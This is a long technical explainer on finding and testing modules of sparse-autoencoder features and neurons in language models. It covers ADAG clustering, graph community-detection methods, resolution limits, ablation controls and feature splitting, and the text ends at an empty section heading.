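Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the analyst should subtract each feature's average effect on the logits over the vocabulary before comparing features. In a vocabulary of two tokens, two features with effects of (3, 2) and (2, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, although they make different tokens more likely. After the subtraction, the similarity is −1.

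The direct effect leaves out everything later layers do with the feature, and this omission matters most for early features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* tested 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, amplifying a feature hardly ever promoted the tokens that its decoder direction favours. Those tokens tended to be the ones on which the feature fires. The decoder directions became a good guide to the output only in about the last third of the layers. An analyst who groups early features by their decoder weights may therefore mistake features that detect the same words for features that promote them.

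A feature that detects a word is easier to mistake for one that promotes it in some models than in others. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features that appear to promote a coherent cluster of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features qualified, but more than half did in the last layer. In Gemma 2, many qualified in both early and late layers. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a feature that detects a word can also appear to promote it. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices.

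When the tokens a feature favours form a cluster, the cluster usually reflects a real effect on the output. Liu and Deng removed such features and compared each with another feature of similar size that fired at the same position but had no coherent cluster. The feature with the cluster had the larger effect on its top token's logit in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

The total effect of a feature also includes the paths through later layers. A common estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the derivative of a token's logit with respect to that activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this estimate because one backward pass covers every feature, whereas an exact measurement needs a separate run for each. They checked the estimates on 30 prompts in Pythia-70M by replacing activations with their values from a contrasting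 prompt. The estimates were generally good but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, which take the derivative at ten points between the original and replacement activations, were considerably more accurate there.

The three measures can differ for the same feature. Suppose its activation is 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 directly to the logit for "Austin" and another 0.2 through later layers. The direct effect is 0.6 and the gradient estimate is 1.0. Ablating the feature might lower the logit by only 0.7, because another feature then crosses its activation threshold and offsets part of the drop.

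### Effects that change with the prompt

A feature always writes the same direction into the residual stream, but its effect on the output can vary widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed SAE features one at a time from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using up to 64 prompts per feature, and compared the changes in the logits. Across three dictionaries, they had enough data for 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Only 25 of these had effects that consistently pointed in one direction, and more than half fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

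Consistent effects were also rare (3 out of 239) among features that take part in copying, translation and applying rules given in the prompt. These features can still work together. In one task, the model had to give arbitrary labels to sets of words. Removing nine of the features lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 94% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the features' effects vary because the right output varies, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits.

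Averaging each feature's effects over prompts before comparing features can make features with different effects look the same. Suppose feature A promotes "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, and feature B does the reverse. Their average effects are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1, even though they never promote the same word on the same prompt. Comparing them on each prompt and then averaging the similarities gives 0. This method still gives 1 for two features that both promote "apple" on the first prompt and "car" on the second.

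### How ADAG measures similarity

*ADAG* also compares units prompt by prompt in this way, but units must have similar inputs as well as similar effects to be grouped together. Its experiments used MLP neurons, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and traced them with a method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The grouping procedure accepts units from any tracing method, so it could be applied to SAE or transcoder features, but *ADAG* does not test this. Its results are therefore evidence about the grouping method, and only indirect evidence about feature modules.

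The procedure has six steps.

1. For each prompt, take the model's five highest output logits and keep every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of their sum.
2. Calculate each neuron's input attribution, a vector showing how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt.
3. Calculate its output contribution, a vector showing how much it adds to or subtracts from each of the five logits.
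4. For each pair of neurons, take the cosine similarity of the input vectors and that of the output vectors, set negative values to zero, and combine the two with the harmonic mean.
5. Average the result over all prompts on which both neurons survived step 1. If there are none, the similarity is zero.
6. Divide the neurons into a chosen number of groups by spectral clustering.

Both vectors come from gradients. If z is the neuron's activation, x_i the embedding of prompt token i and ℓ_j one of the output logits, their entries are

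$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}, \qquad c_j = z\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial z}.$$

Taking gradients with respect to the whole prompt matters because a neuron's activation may depend on distant text. In a sample of neurons from every layer, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers.

If s_in and s_out are the two cosine similarities after setting negative values to zero, the combined similarity on one prompt is

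$$s = \frac{2\,s_{\mathrm{in}}\,s_{\mathrm{out}}}{s_{\mathrm{in}}+s_{\mathrm{out}}},$$

or zero if both are zero. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, s is 1.08/1.5, or 0.72. With 0.9 and −0.5, the negative value becomes zero and so does s. A plain average would give 0.2 in the second case and leave the pair weakly connected.

The second case is common. Two neurons may both respond to "Dallas", one promoting "Austin" and the other suppressing it. If they were grouped together, their effects would partly cancel, as they do in a merged supernode. The input vectors separate a neuron that promotes "Austin" in response to "Dallas" from one that promotes it in response to "capital".

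Setting negative values to zero on each prompt can also leave a fairly strong connection between two neurons that often have opposite effects. If their combined similarity is 0.8 on half the prompts and their effects are opposite on the other half, their average is still 0.4. An analyst can find such pairs by recording how often the output similarity is negative.

Step 5 also limits the method because two neurons can be similar only if both matter on at least one of the same prompts, though they need not fire on the same token. Any two "during" features would have a similarity of zero if they never mattered on the same prompt, although spectral clustering might still group them through a third feature similar to both. To connect features that never appear in the same text, an analyst needs a comparison that does not depend on shared prompts, such as comparing direct effects for features in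 late layers.

### Testing the groups on state capitals

*ADAG* tested the grouping on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It compared the harmonic mean of the similarities with their plain average, and with the standard algorithms k-means and Ward clustering applied directly to the combined input and output vectors. Each cell in the table gives the result for 16 groups, then for 64.

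| Method | Pairs with opposite effects | Silhouette score | Variation in group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.34, 0.39 |
| Plain average | 1.3%, 0.5% | −0.10, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.40 |
| k-means | 14.4%, 10.3% | −0.06, 0.02 | 2.97, 4.16 |
| Ward | 14.6%, 12.4% | −0.08, −0.05 | 3.28, 5.18 |

The first results column is the share of neuron pairs within a group whose effects have opposite signs on every traced output. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest group. The last column is the standard deviation of group size divided by the average group size. It is high for k-means and Ward because a few groups contain most of the neurons.

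The harmonic mean best separates opposite effects, but the separation also depends on the clustering step. The share of opposite pairs at 64 groups rose to 11.7% with a variant of spectral clustering that does not normalise for each neuron's total similarity. Two neurons with zero similarity have no direct connection, but they can still end up in the same group through their neighbours.

A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so even the best division separates the groups poorly. The score is also computed from the same kind of vectors as the grouping, so it checks the clustering but is not evidence that the model uses these groups.

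A separate test measured how well descriptions of groups could be used to predict the input and output vectors. One language model wrote the descriptions, another made the predictions, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. On eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question, automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's descriptions. Each automatic score was the best of 20 attempts, which accounts for some of the advantage on outputs. Because the groups were made by hand, the test doesn't show how well the automatic grouping works.

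Ablation provides more direct evidence. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group that promotes the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. These changes are consistent with the first group identifying the state and the second selecting its capital. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed.

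The labels were less reliable in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 1%, although the label suggests no connection to Texas. The researchers consider it a broad group for capitals.

### Addition and unsafe advice

Patel and colleagues' description-based groups rarely captured how the model adds numbers. ADAG's groups came closer, though the comparison is loose because Patel and colleagues used transcoder features in a different model. Using all 10,000 sums in its dataset and 256 groups, ADAG found one group for even sums and another active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140. On 18 + 24, removing a group for even sums raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%, as expected if the group helps the model rule out odd answers. However, neither removing nor doubling any single group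 changed the top answer, 42.

The researchers then studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give unsafe medical advice. They traced many variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups and intervened on each group while the model answered the original prompt. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were unsafe. Removing a group of 13 neurons linked to redirecting the user to safer advice raised this to 88%. Relative to the same 28% baseline, doubling the activations of a different group, which had 23 neurons, raised the share to 90%, and removing that group lowered it to 12%.

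Effects this large suggest that the model depends on both groups, though removing the first also made 21% of the answers incoherent, up from 5%. Smaller changes are weak evidence because shifts of 10 or 20 points are not unusual. For 16 of the 20 groups, removal left the rate of unsafe answers anywhere between 18% and 56%. Even a large effect doesn't show that a group is specific to unsafe answers. Removing one group eliminated them altogether, but the researchers think this group helps the model follow instructions in general.

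### Clustering contexts instead of features

Marks and colleagues had already used clustering without human labels in 2024, but they clustered contexts rather than features. The difference can be shown with a table that has a row for each piece of text, a column for each feature, and that feature's effect on the next token in each cell. ADAG groups the columns, which are its units. Marks and colleagues grouped the rows, then looked for the features that mattered in each group.

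They collected passages on which Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and confidently, leaving out those where it could repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. They represented each passage as a vector, trying several kinds, including feature activations, estimated feature effects and gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. For most of these, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 passages. For the weight gradients, they used k-means on 100,000 passages because spectral clustering would have taken too much compute.

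For each cluster of passages, they then estimated every SAE feature's effect on the model's prediction of the correct next token and kept the features with the largest effects, along with the connections between them. This gave thousands of sets of features, each tied to one behaviour. These sets can overlap, unlike modules made by dividing the features into separate groups. For example, a feature that detects plural nouns can belong to every set in which plurals matter.

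The sets also showed that features with the same effect on the output can work through different mechanisms. One cluster consisted of passages followed by "to" and a verb. Within it, some features detected words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to", while others detected an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both groups of features promoted "to", but largely through separate paths. Grouping features only by their output effects could merge the two, while ADAG's input vectors might keep them apart.

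Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate such clusters is an open problem, and they support their own clusters mainly with examples. The approach is most useful when an analyst does not know in advance which behaviours to study. ADAG must start from a set of prompts about one behaviour, which clustering contexts can supply.

### The choice of outputs and number of groups

Two features can look alike or opposed depending on which outputs the analyst traces. Suppose both add 0.4 to the logit for "Austin" and 0.1 to that for "Texas". If the analyst traces only these two tokens, the features' output similarity is 1. If one feature also adds 0.6 to the logit for "Dallas" and the other subtracts 0.6, tracing all three tokens gives a similarity of −0.36. ADAG traces five outputs by default, so the similarity leaves out a feature's effect on the sixth most likely token.

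Short vectors are also often similar by chance. Two random vectors with five entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.37 on average, ignoring the sign. Tracing more outputs or using many prompts reduces this problem, but chance similarities from different prompts can't fully cancel because of the cut-off at zero. Shuffling the output vectors among the neurons on each prompt would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

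The analyst also chooses the number of groups. *ADAG* sets it by hand, to 64 for state capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition. The state capitals questions covered cities across the United States, and many of the 64 groups concerned a single state, but most states would have had to share a group if there had been only 16. A separate Texas group at one choice of group number is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate Texas unit.

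Features may also have similar effects simply because they are near-copies produced by feature splitting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features close to the direction for a target behaviour tend to steer the model about equally well. Comparing the decoder directions of a group's members will reveal many such cases.

### Features that redirect attention

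Some features affect the output by changing which earlier tokens a later token attends to. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it could attend to, and attends more to tokens whose keys match the query. ADAG blocks gradients through queries and keys, so a neuron that only redirects attention gets an output contribution of zero, and ADAG drops it in the first step. Attribution graphs also miss this kind of effect when they hold attention patterns fixed. Ablating a feature and measuring the change in output includes the effect, as long as the attention patterns can change.

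Liu and Deng found SAE features with this role by multiplying decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next attention layer. This gives a score for how strongly a token with one feature would attend to a token with another. They looked for features that, in at least one head, would direct over 95% of their attention to ten other features. They also looked for features that would attract an average of over 25% of the attention from their ten strongest queries.

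These scores treat each feature as if it were alone in the residual stream, so Liu and Deng checked them by ablation on real prompts. Removing a feature from the first group changed attention more than removing a matched feature, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000 across layers and models. For features that attract attention, the ratios ranged from 9 to 37.

Attention scores were highest in the middle layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that features in these layers neither match their input tokens nor promote clear output tokens. In Gemma 2, features without a coherent cluster of output tokens also tended to have higher attention scores than features with one. Comparing output effects is therefore least informative for many of the features that may help route information between tokens. Comparing their query and key vectors could group them by that role instead. ADAG's clustering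 can use additional similarity measures, but the paper leaves attention to future work.

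## Dividing the graph and testing the modules

An algorithm will divide almost any feature graph into groups, even one whose edges are pure noise. The number and size of the groups depend on the method and its settings. The analyst therefore has to compare the division with what chance produces, then test the groups on the model.

### Methods of division

To find connected components, as Deng and colleagues did, the analyst only has to choose a cut-off weight and drop the edges below it. However, one stray edge can merge two modules. If features have two edges each on average, random edges are enough to put about 80% of them into a single component. The cut-off therefore has to be strict, but this also removes the weaker edges that hold some modules together.

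Modularity is less sensitive to a stray edge because it compares the edge weight inside groups with the amount expected by chance. Analysts often add a resolution parameter, γ:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{\alpha} \left[ \frac{l_\alpha}{M} - \gamma \left( \frac{d_\alpha}{2M} \right)^2 \right].$$

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Q. A higher γ increases the penalty for large groups, so the best division has more, smaller groups.

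No practical algorithm is certain to find the best division of a large graph. The Louvain algorithm approximates it by starting with every feature in its own group and moving features one at a time to wherever the move raises the score most. When no move helps, it turns each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

Louvain can move a feature that was the only link between two halves of its old group, and may then keep the disconnected halves together. In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Rerunning Louvain from its own result raised the score but made this problem worse. Their Leiden algorithm splits each group into well-connected parts before turning those parts into nodes, so the parts can still separate later. Leiden is the safer choice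 for features because it guarantees that every group is connected.

The usual version of spectral clustering looks for a division with a low normalised cut. To calculate the normalised cut, divide the weight of the edges leaving each group by the group's total degree, then add the results. Separating two triangles joined by one edge gives 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by degree discourages very small groups. If the analyst chooses the wrong number of groups, the algorithm has to split or merge real modules.

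### The resolution limit

Even a perfect search for the highest Q can miss small modules in a large graph. Merging groups A and B raises the score if the number of edges between them, l_AB, satisfies

$$l_{AB} > \gamma\,\frac{d_A d_B}{2M} .$$

With γ = 1, the right side is the number of edges expected by chance, which shrinks as the graph grows. For example, a graph with a million edges might contain two groups of 25 features, with an edge between every pair of features in the same group. Each group then has a total degree of about 600, so the expected number of edges between the groups is 600² / 2,000,000, or 0.18. A single edge between them is therefore enough to make merging worthwhile.

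Fortunato and Barthélemy identified this problem in *Resolution limit in community detection*. They found that a module is most likely to contain undetected smaller ones if it has around √(2M) internal edges or fewer, which is about 1,400 in this graph. Many plausible feature modules have fewer internal edges than that. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) adds that Q is extremely sensitive even to individual edges.

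A ring of cliques shows the effect. Each clique has five features, all connected to one another, and a single edge links it to the next clique. With 20 cliques, giving each its own group scores 0.859, and merging neighbouring cliques in pairs scores 0.855. With 30 cliques, the separate groups score 0.876 and the merged pairs 0.888. *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness* (2020) uses the same construction to show that the wrong division scores higher once there are enough cliques. Adding features elsewhere in the graph can therefore change a module even when its own edges stay the same.

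Raising γ above about 1.36 would separate the 30 cliques again. But Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues showed in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2008) that an adjustable parameter only moves the threshold. They knew of no principle for choosing its value, and they doubted that any single value could find all the groups in a graph if the groups vary widely in size. In their clearest modular-addition model, Bushnaq and colleagues had to lower γ from 1 to 0.5 by hand. They knew which frequencies the modules should separate, but an analyst of a language model usually doesn't know the correct modules in advance and so can't tune γ to match them.

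The Constant Potts Model (CPM) avoids the resolution limit by leaving the size of the whole graph out of the score:

$$H = \sum_{\alpha} \left[ l_\alpha - \gamma\,\frac{n_\alpha (n_\alpha - 1)}{2} \right].$$

Here n_α is the number of features in group α. Merging two groups raises H only if more than γ n_A n_B edges connect them, so γ acts as a density threshold. The density of edges should be above γ within groups and below γ between them. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) introduced this model as perhaps the simplest useful one without a resolution limit. In the ring of cliques, any γ between 0.04 and 1 gives the correct division, however many cliques there are.

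With weighted edges, γ becomes a threshold on the average weight per pair. Shilov and colleagues weighted their edges by z-scores, which measure how far co-occurrence exceeds chance, and used six values of γ from 32 to 1,024. Pooling the groups from all six explained 10.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single value. CPM does not adjust for a feature's degree, so the edge weights have to correct for features that fire often, which phi and z-scores do but raw counts do not.

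| Method | What it looks for | What sets group size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | Features linked by any path | Edge cut-off | One stray edge merges two modules |
| Louvain on Q | More weight inside groups than degrees predict | Resolution γ | Merges small modules and can leave groups disconnected |
| Leiden on Q | The same | Resolution γ | Merges small modules |
| Leiden on CPM | Groups denser than a threshold | Density γ | One threshold has to suit every module |
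| Spectral clustering | Few edges cut relative to degree | Number of groups | Splits or merges modules to reach the chosen number |

### Features with several roles

All of these methods put each feature in exactly one group. Suppose a plural-noun feature helps the model choose between "is" and "are", and also between "this" and "these". If the algorithm assigns it to the verb group, removing that group also damages the choice of "these". Keeping only the determiner group fails to preserve that choice, because the plural feature is missing. Both modules then look faulty because the algorithm had to put a shared feature in only one of them.

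Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their neuron groups. Pooling divisions made at several resolutions lets a neuron appear in more than one candidate group, but each division still places it in only one. Some methods allow overlap directly. K-clique percolation joins two sets of k fully connected nodes into one group if they share k − 1 nodes. With k = 3, two triangles that share only one node form two groups, and that node belongs to both.

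### Comparing the division with chance

A high Q can come from sparsity alone. Suppose 10,000 features form one ring, each with an edge to its two neighbours. Every feature has the same position in the graph, so there are no modules to find. But cutting the ring into 100 arcs of 100 features keeps 99% of the edges inside groups, compared with 1% expected by chance, so Q is 0.98.

The expected share in the formula for Q doesn't correct for this, because it is the average for a fixed division, while the algorithm searches for the division that scores highest. A fair comparison runs the same search on random graphs. To make a random graph, the analyst repeatedly picks two edges, a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b. Every feature keeps its number of edges, but any modules disappear. In a Jacobian graph, each swap must also keep edges running from inputs to outputs. Rewiring the large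 ring produces a few separate rings that also score about 0.98, so the original score is no evidence of modules.

Rewiring tests only how the edges are arranged. Shuffling activations, as in the conditional-dependence work, tests whether the edges themselves exceed what chance would produce. But shuffling token by token also breaks up the bursts in which features fire. When co-activation is counted by passage, a stricter test shifts each feature's whole activation record by a different random distance. This keeps the bursts but destroys the alignment between features.

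### Repeating the division

Louvain and Leiden make random choices, such as the order in which they visit features, so different random starts can give different groups. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two divisions agree. Let A be the number of feature pairs that share a group in the first division, B the number in the second, T the number in both, and N the number of all possible pairs. The index is

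$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{T - AB/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/N} .$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. If six features are in two groups of three and one feature moves to the other group, then A = 6, B = 7, T = 4 and N = 15, so the index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. A single move lowers the index this much because the groups are so small.

Agreement between random starts shows only that the algorithm is stable on one graph. To test whether the modules also depend on the choice of text, the analyst draws new samples, rebuilds the graph from each and divides it again. The samples should consist of whole documents, since neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as independent evidence. Shilov and colleagues found that their groups were sensitive to both the data and the resolution. It also helps to record how often each feature stays with the rest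 of its module, because a module may keep a stable core while its other members change.

### The attention-head graph of GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied some of these checks to a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The nodes are parts of the model instead of learned features, but the method of division is the same. Wang used the weights to calculate how closely the directions one head writes to match those a later head reads from. A head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, so each pair has three possible connections. Of the 28,512 candidates, 1,051 were strong enough to keep, with an expected false discovery rate of at most 5%.

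The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links. Louvain divided it into five groups of 19 to 38 heads. Over ten random starts, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine of the ten divisions had five groups. The adjusted Rand index between the first division and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67.

Wang does not report Q for rewired copies of the graph. In a random graph of N nodes where each pair has a link with probability p, a standard approximation for the highest Q is 0.97 √((1 − p)/(pN)). For 133 nodes and 717 links, this is about 0.28. This rough estimate ignores link weights and differences in degree, but it suggests that the observed Q is no higher than chance would produce.

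The agreement between starts is better evidence, because a random graph usually has many different divisions with nearly equal Q. Repeating the calculation on rewired copies of the graph would show how unusual 0.84 is. In all ten divisions, one group contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which help it repeat a sequence from earlier in the prompt.

A group can also be statistically distinctive without being useful for an intervention. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) divided the components of Llama models into groups by the skills they support. Each group had a distinct mix of skills (p < 0.05), but fine-tuning the components associated with a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning a random set of the same size.

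### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

Shilov and colleagues use three causal tests, all based on the KL divergence from the original prediction, p. Let C be the group and S the layers in which the analyst tests it. The three quantities are

$$\text{necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{without } C}),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{only } C \text{ in } S}),$$

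$$\text{layer necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{without } S}).$$

The necessity test ablates the group's neurons in those layers. The sufficiency test keeps the group and ablates the other MLP neurons in the same layers. The layer necessity test ablates both the group and those other neurons. The last two tests also keep a few neurons that matter for more than 20% of prompts. A group passes if necessity and layer necessity are at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2, where a low sufficiency score means the ablation preserved the prediction.

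The invented values below show why all three tests matter.

| Group | Necessity (at least 0.7) | Sufficiency (at most 0.2) | Layer necessity (at least 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mechanism | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| One part of a mechanism | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Mechanism with a backup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Any group in unimportant layers | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last group passes the sufficiency test because the prediction would survive with nothing left in those layers. Layer necessity exposes this.

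Backups occur in practice. Shilov and colleagues kept only subsets of the six "an" neurons, along with the neurons that matter for many prompts, and ablated the rest in those layers. Keeping one pair gave a divergence of 0.07, almost as low as keeping all six. Removing that pair and keeping the other four gave 0.65, just below the threshold for necessity. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave 0.68, compared with 4.56 for keeping none of the six, even though the other five can replace it.

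With SAE features, the analyst must also decide what to do with the reconstruction error. If the analyst keeps it while setting the features outside the group to zero, it may carry information that the group lacks, making the group look more sufficient than it is. If the analyst removes it, a good group may fail the test because the dictionary is incomplete. Reporting both results shows how much this choice affects the outcome.

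Some groups will pass by chance if the analyst tries many groups and many sets of layers. Shilov and colleagues measured this by shuffling neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves each group's size and layers. On a smaller sample, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, while the real groups explained 9.9%.

### Controls for the size of a group

Removing many units can damage a model regardless of what those units do, so an ablation needs random groups of the same size for comparison. Wang tested the group containing the induction heads on prompts with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicts the copy than the original. Wang held the heads' outputs at their average values instead of setting them to zero, since later layers may rely on a constant part of each output.

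Ablating all 30 heads in the group removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and ablating only the other 25 removed 72.9%. The two figures total more than 94.7%, so the two sets partly depend on each other or duplicate each other's function. The group therefore includes heads that matter for copying but would be missed by a search for individual induction heads.

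The result is strong evidence for this group, even though Q was unremarkable. It is not evidence for the other four groups, because Wang ablated only the one whose function was already known. Removing the 30 heads also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so it damaged more than the copying of random tokens.

The controls were much less informative for some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets matched by layer removed 97.1% of the copying advantage, so the group's 101.3% is weak evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of the 1,024 heads, and a control matched by layer had to include 222 of the group's own heads. That control removed 90.5% of the advantage, while sets of 443 heads drawn only from outside the group removed 2.9%. A module this large is hard to test because too few comparable units remain outside it.

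### Specificity and consistency

A group can pass every test on one task because the model relies on it for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how specific such groups are to one task. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, a multiple-choice question about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

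They ran 1,000 prompts per task and used gradients to estimate how much each unit mattered. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. For each prompt they kept the top 10% of units, and the task's circuit consisted of the units kept on at least half of the prompts. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit.

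They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. Their version of necessity subtracts the effect of a random control:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{original accuracy}} .$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% without the circuit and to 70% without a random set of the same size, necessity is 50/80, or about 0.63. For specificity, let Δ_A(B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. With K tasks in all, the specificity gap for A is

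$$\Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A(B) .$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing other circuits lowers it by an average of 30, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means the task's own circuit matters no more to the task than the other circuits do on average.

Circuits of whole components were consistent but not specific. Their median consistency across models and tasks was 88.6%, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. Neuron circuits had a median consistency of 3.9% and an average gap of 29.4 points. These results held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero. The attribution method had a larger effect on which units they found. Component circuits that two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while those that one method found for two different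 tasks averaged 0.56.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features at each of the 26 layers. They held the reconstruction error fixed, so the model gave its original output until they ablated something. The results for features were much closer to those for neurons than to those for components.

| Gemma 2 2B | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
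|---|---|---|---|
| Units in total | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Consistency | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Most of the features' advantage over neurons in consistency came from addition, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. When Li and Subramani required a feature to matter on 75% of prompts instead of half, consistency was at most 8.4% on any task. They got similar results on the three tasks where they tried dictionaries four times as wide. The feature circuits were also smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits.

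Removing a task's own features eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's features reduced accuracy on these four tasks by an average of 26% to 31%. An analyst who had studied only one task could easily have attributed the whole drop to a task-specific module.

In the task with two names, removing the 256 features shared by most prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. A module found by averaging over one task may therefore describe the wording of the prompts. Testing it on the same task with different wording would reveal this.

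Boolean logic was not a useful test of necessity. The model answered 51% of the two-choice questions correctly, which is about what guessing would give, so its accuracy could hardly drop.

These circuits are sets of important features that Li and Subramani did not obtain by dividing a graph. A module found by clustering could be more specific, as Deng and colleagues' country components seem to be. The fixed reconstruction error may also have protected some information from ablation, since it contained up to 53% of the variance in the model's activity at one layer. Even so, a large effect on one task is little evidence of what else a group does.

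### What a report of a module should state

1. The model, the dictionary's type, width and layers, and how much of the model's activity it fails to reconstruct.
2. The edge measure, the text behind it, the cut-offs, and which features the analyst excluded.
3. The algorithm, its resolution or number of groups, and the range of settings over which the module appears.
4. Q for the graph and for rewired copies, with the same algorithm and settings.
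5. The adjusted Rand index across random starts and across new samples of text, and which members of the module change.
6. Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity on new prompts, including the spread of results as well as the average.
7. What replaced the ablated activations, and what happened to the reconstruction error.
8. The same results for random groups with matching size, layers and activity.
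9. The effect on related tasks, unrelated tasks, ordinary text, and the original task in different words, with the model's accuracy before the ablation.
10. How many groups the analyst tested, how many passed, and how the analyst chose the ones in the report.

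## How feature splitting and absorption change the modules

Rewired graphs, random control groups and ablations all use the dictionary's existing features, so they can fail to reveal that a module exists only because of how the dictionary divides the model's activity. Feature splitting replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Feature absorption leaves a general feature inactive on tokens where a more specific feature has replaced it. Either can change the modules even when the model stays the same.

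### The first evidence of splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. With 512 features, a single feature fired on base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three covered the same text: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 features, many more covered it.

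The letter and digit features promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature gives digits much less weight. Other splits change the output more. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues suggested that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. They also found that features may both split and merge as the dictionary gets larger, so the refinement is not a tree.

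Later work gave more weight to how larger dictionaries merge features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two features fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a feature for blue. An analyst who might have found a colour module and a shape module now has nine features that each belong in both.

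### The first evidence of absorption

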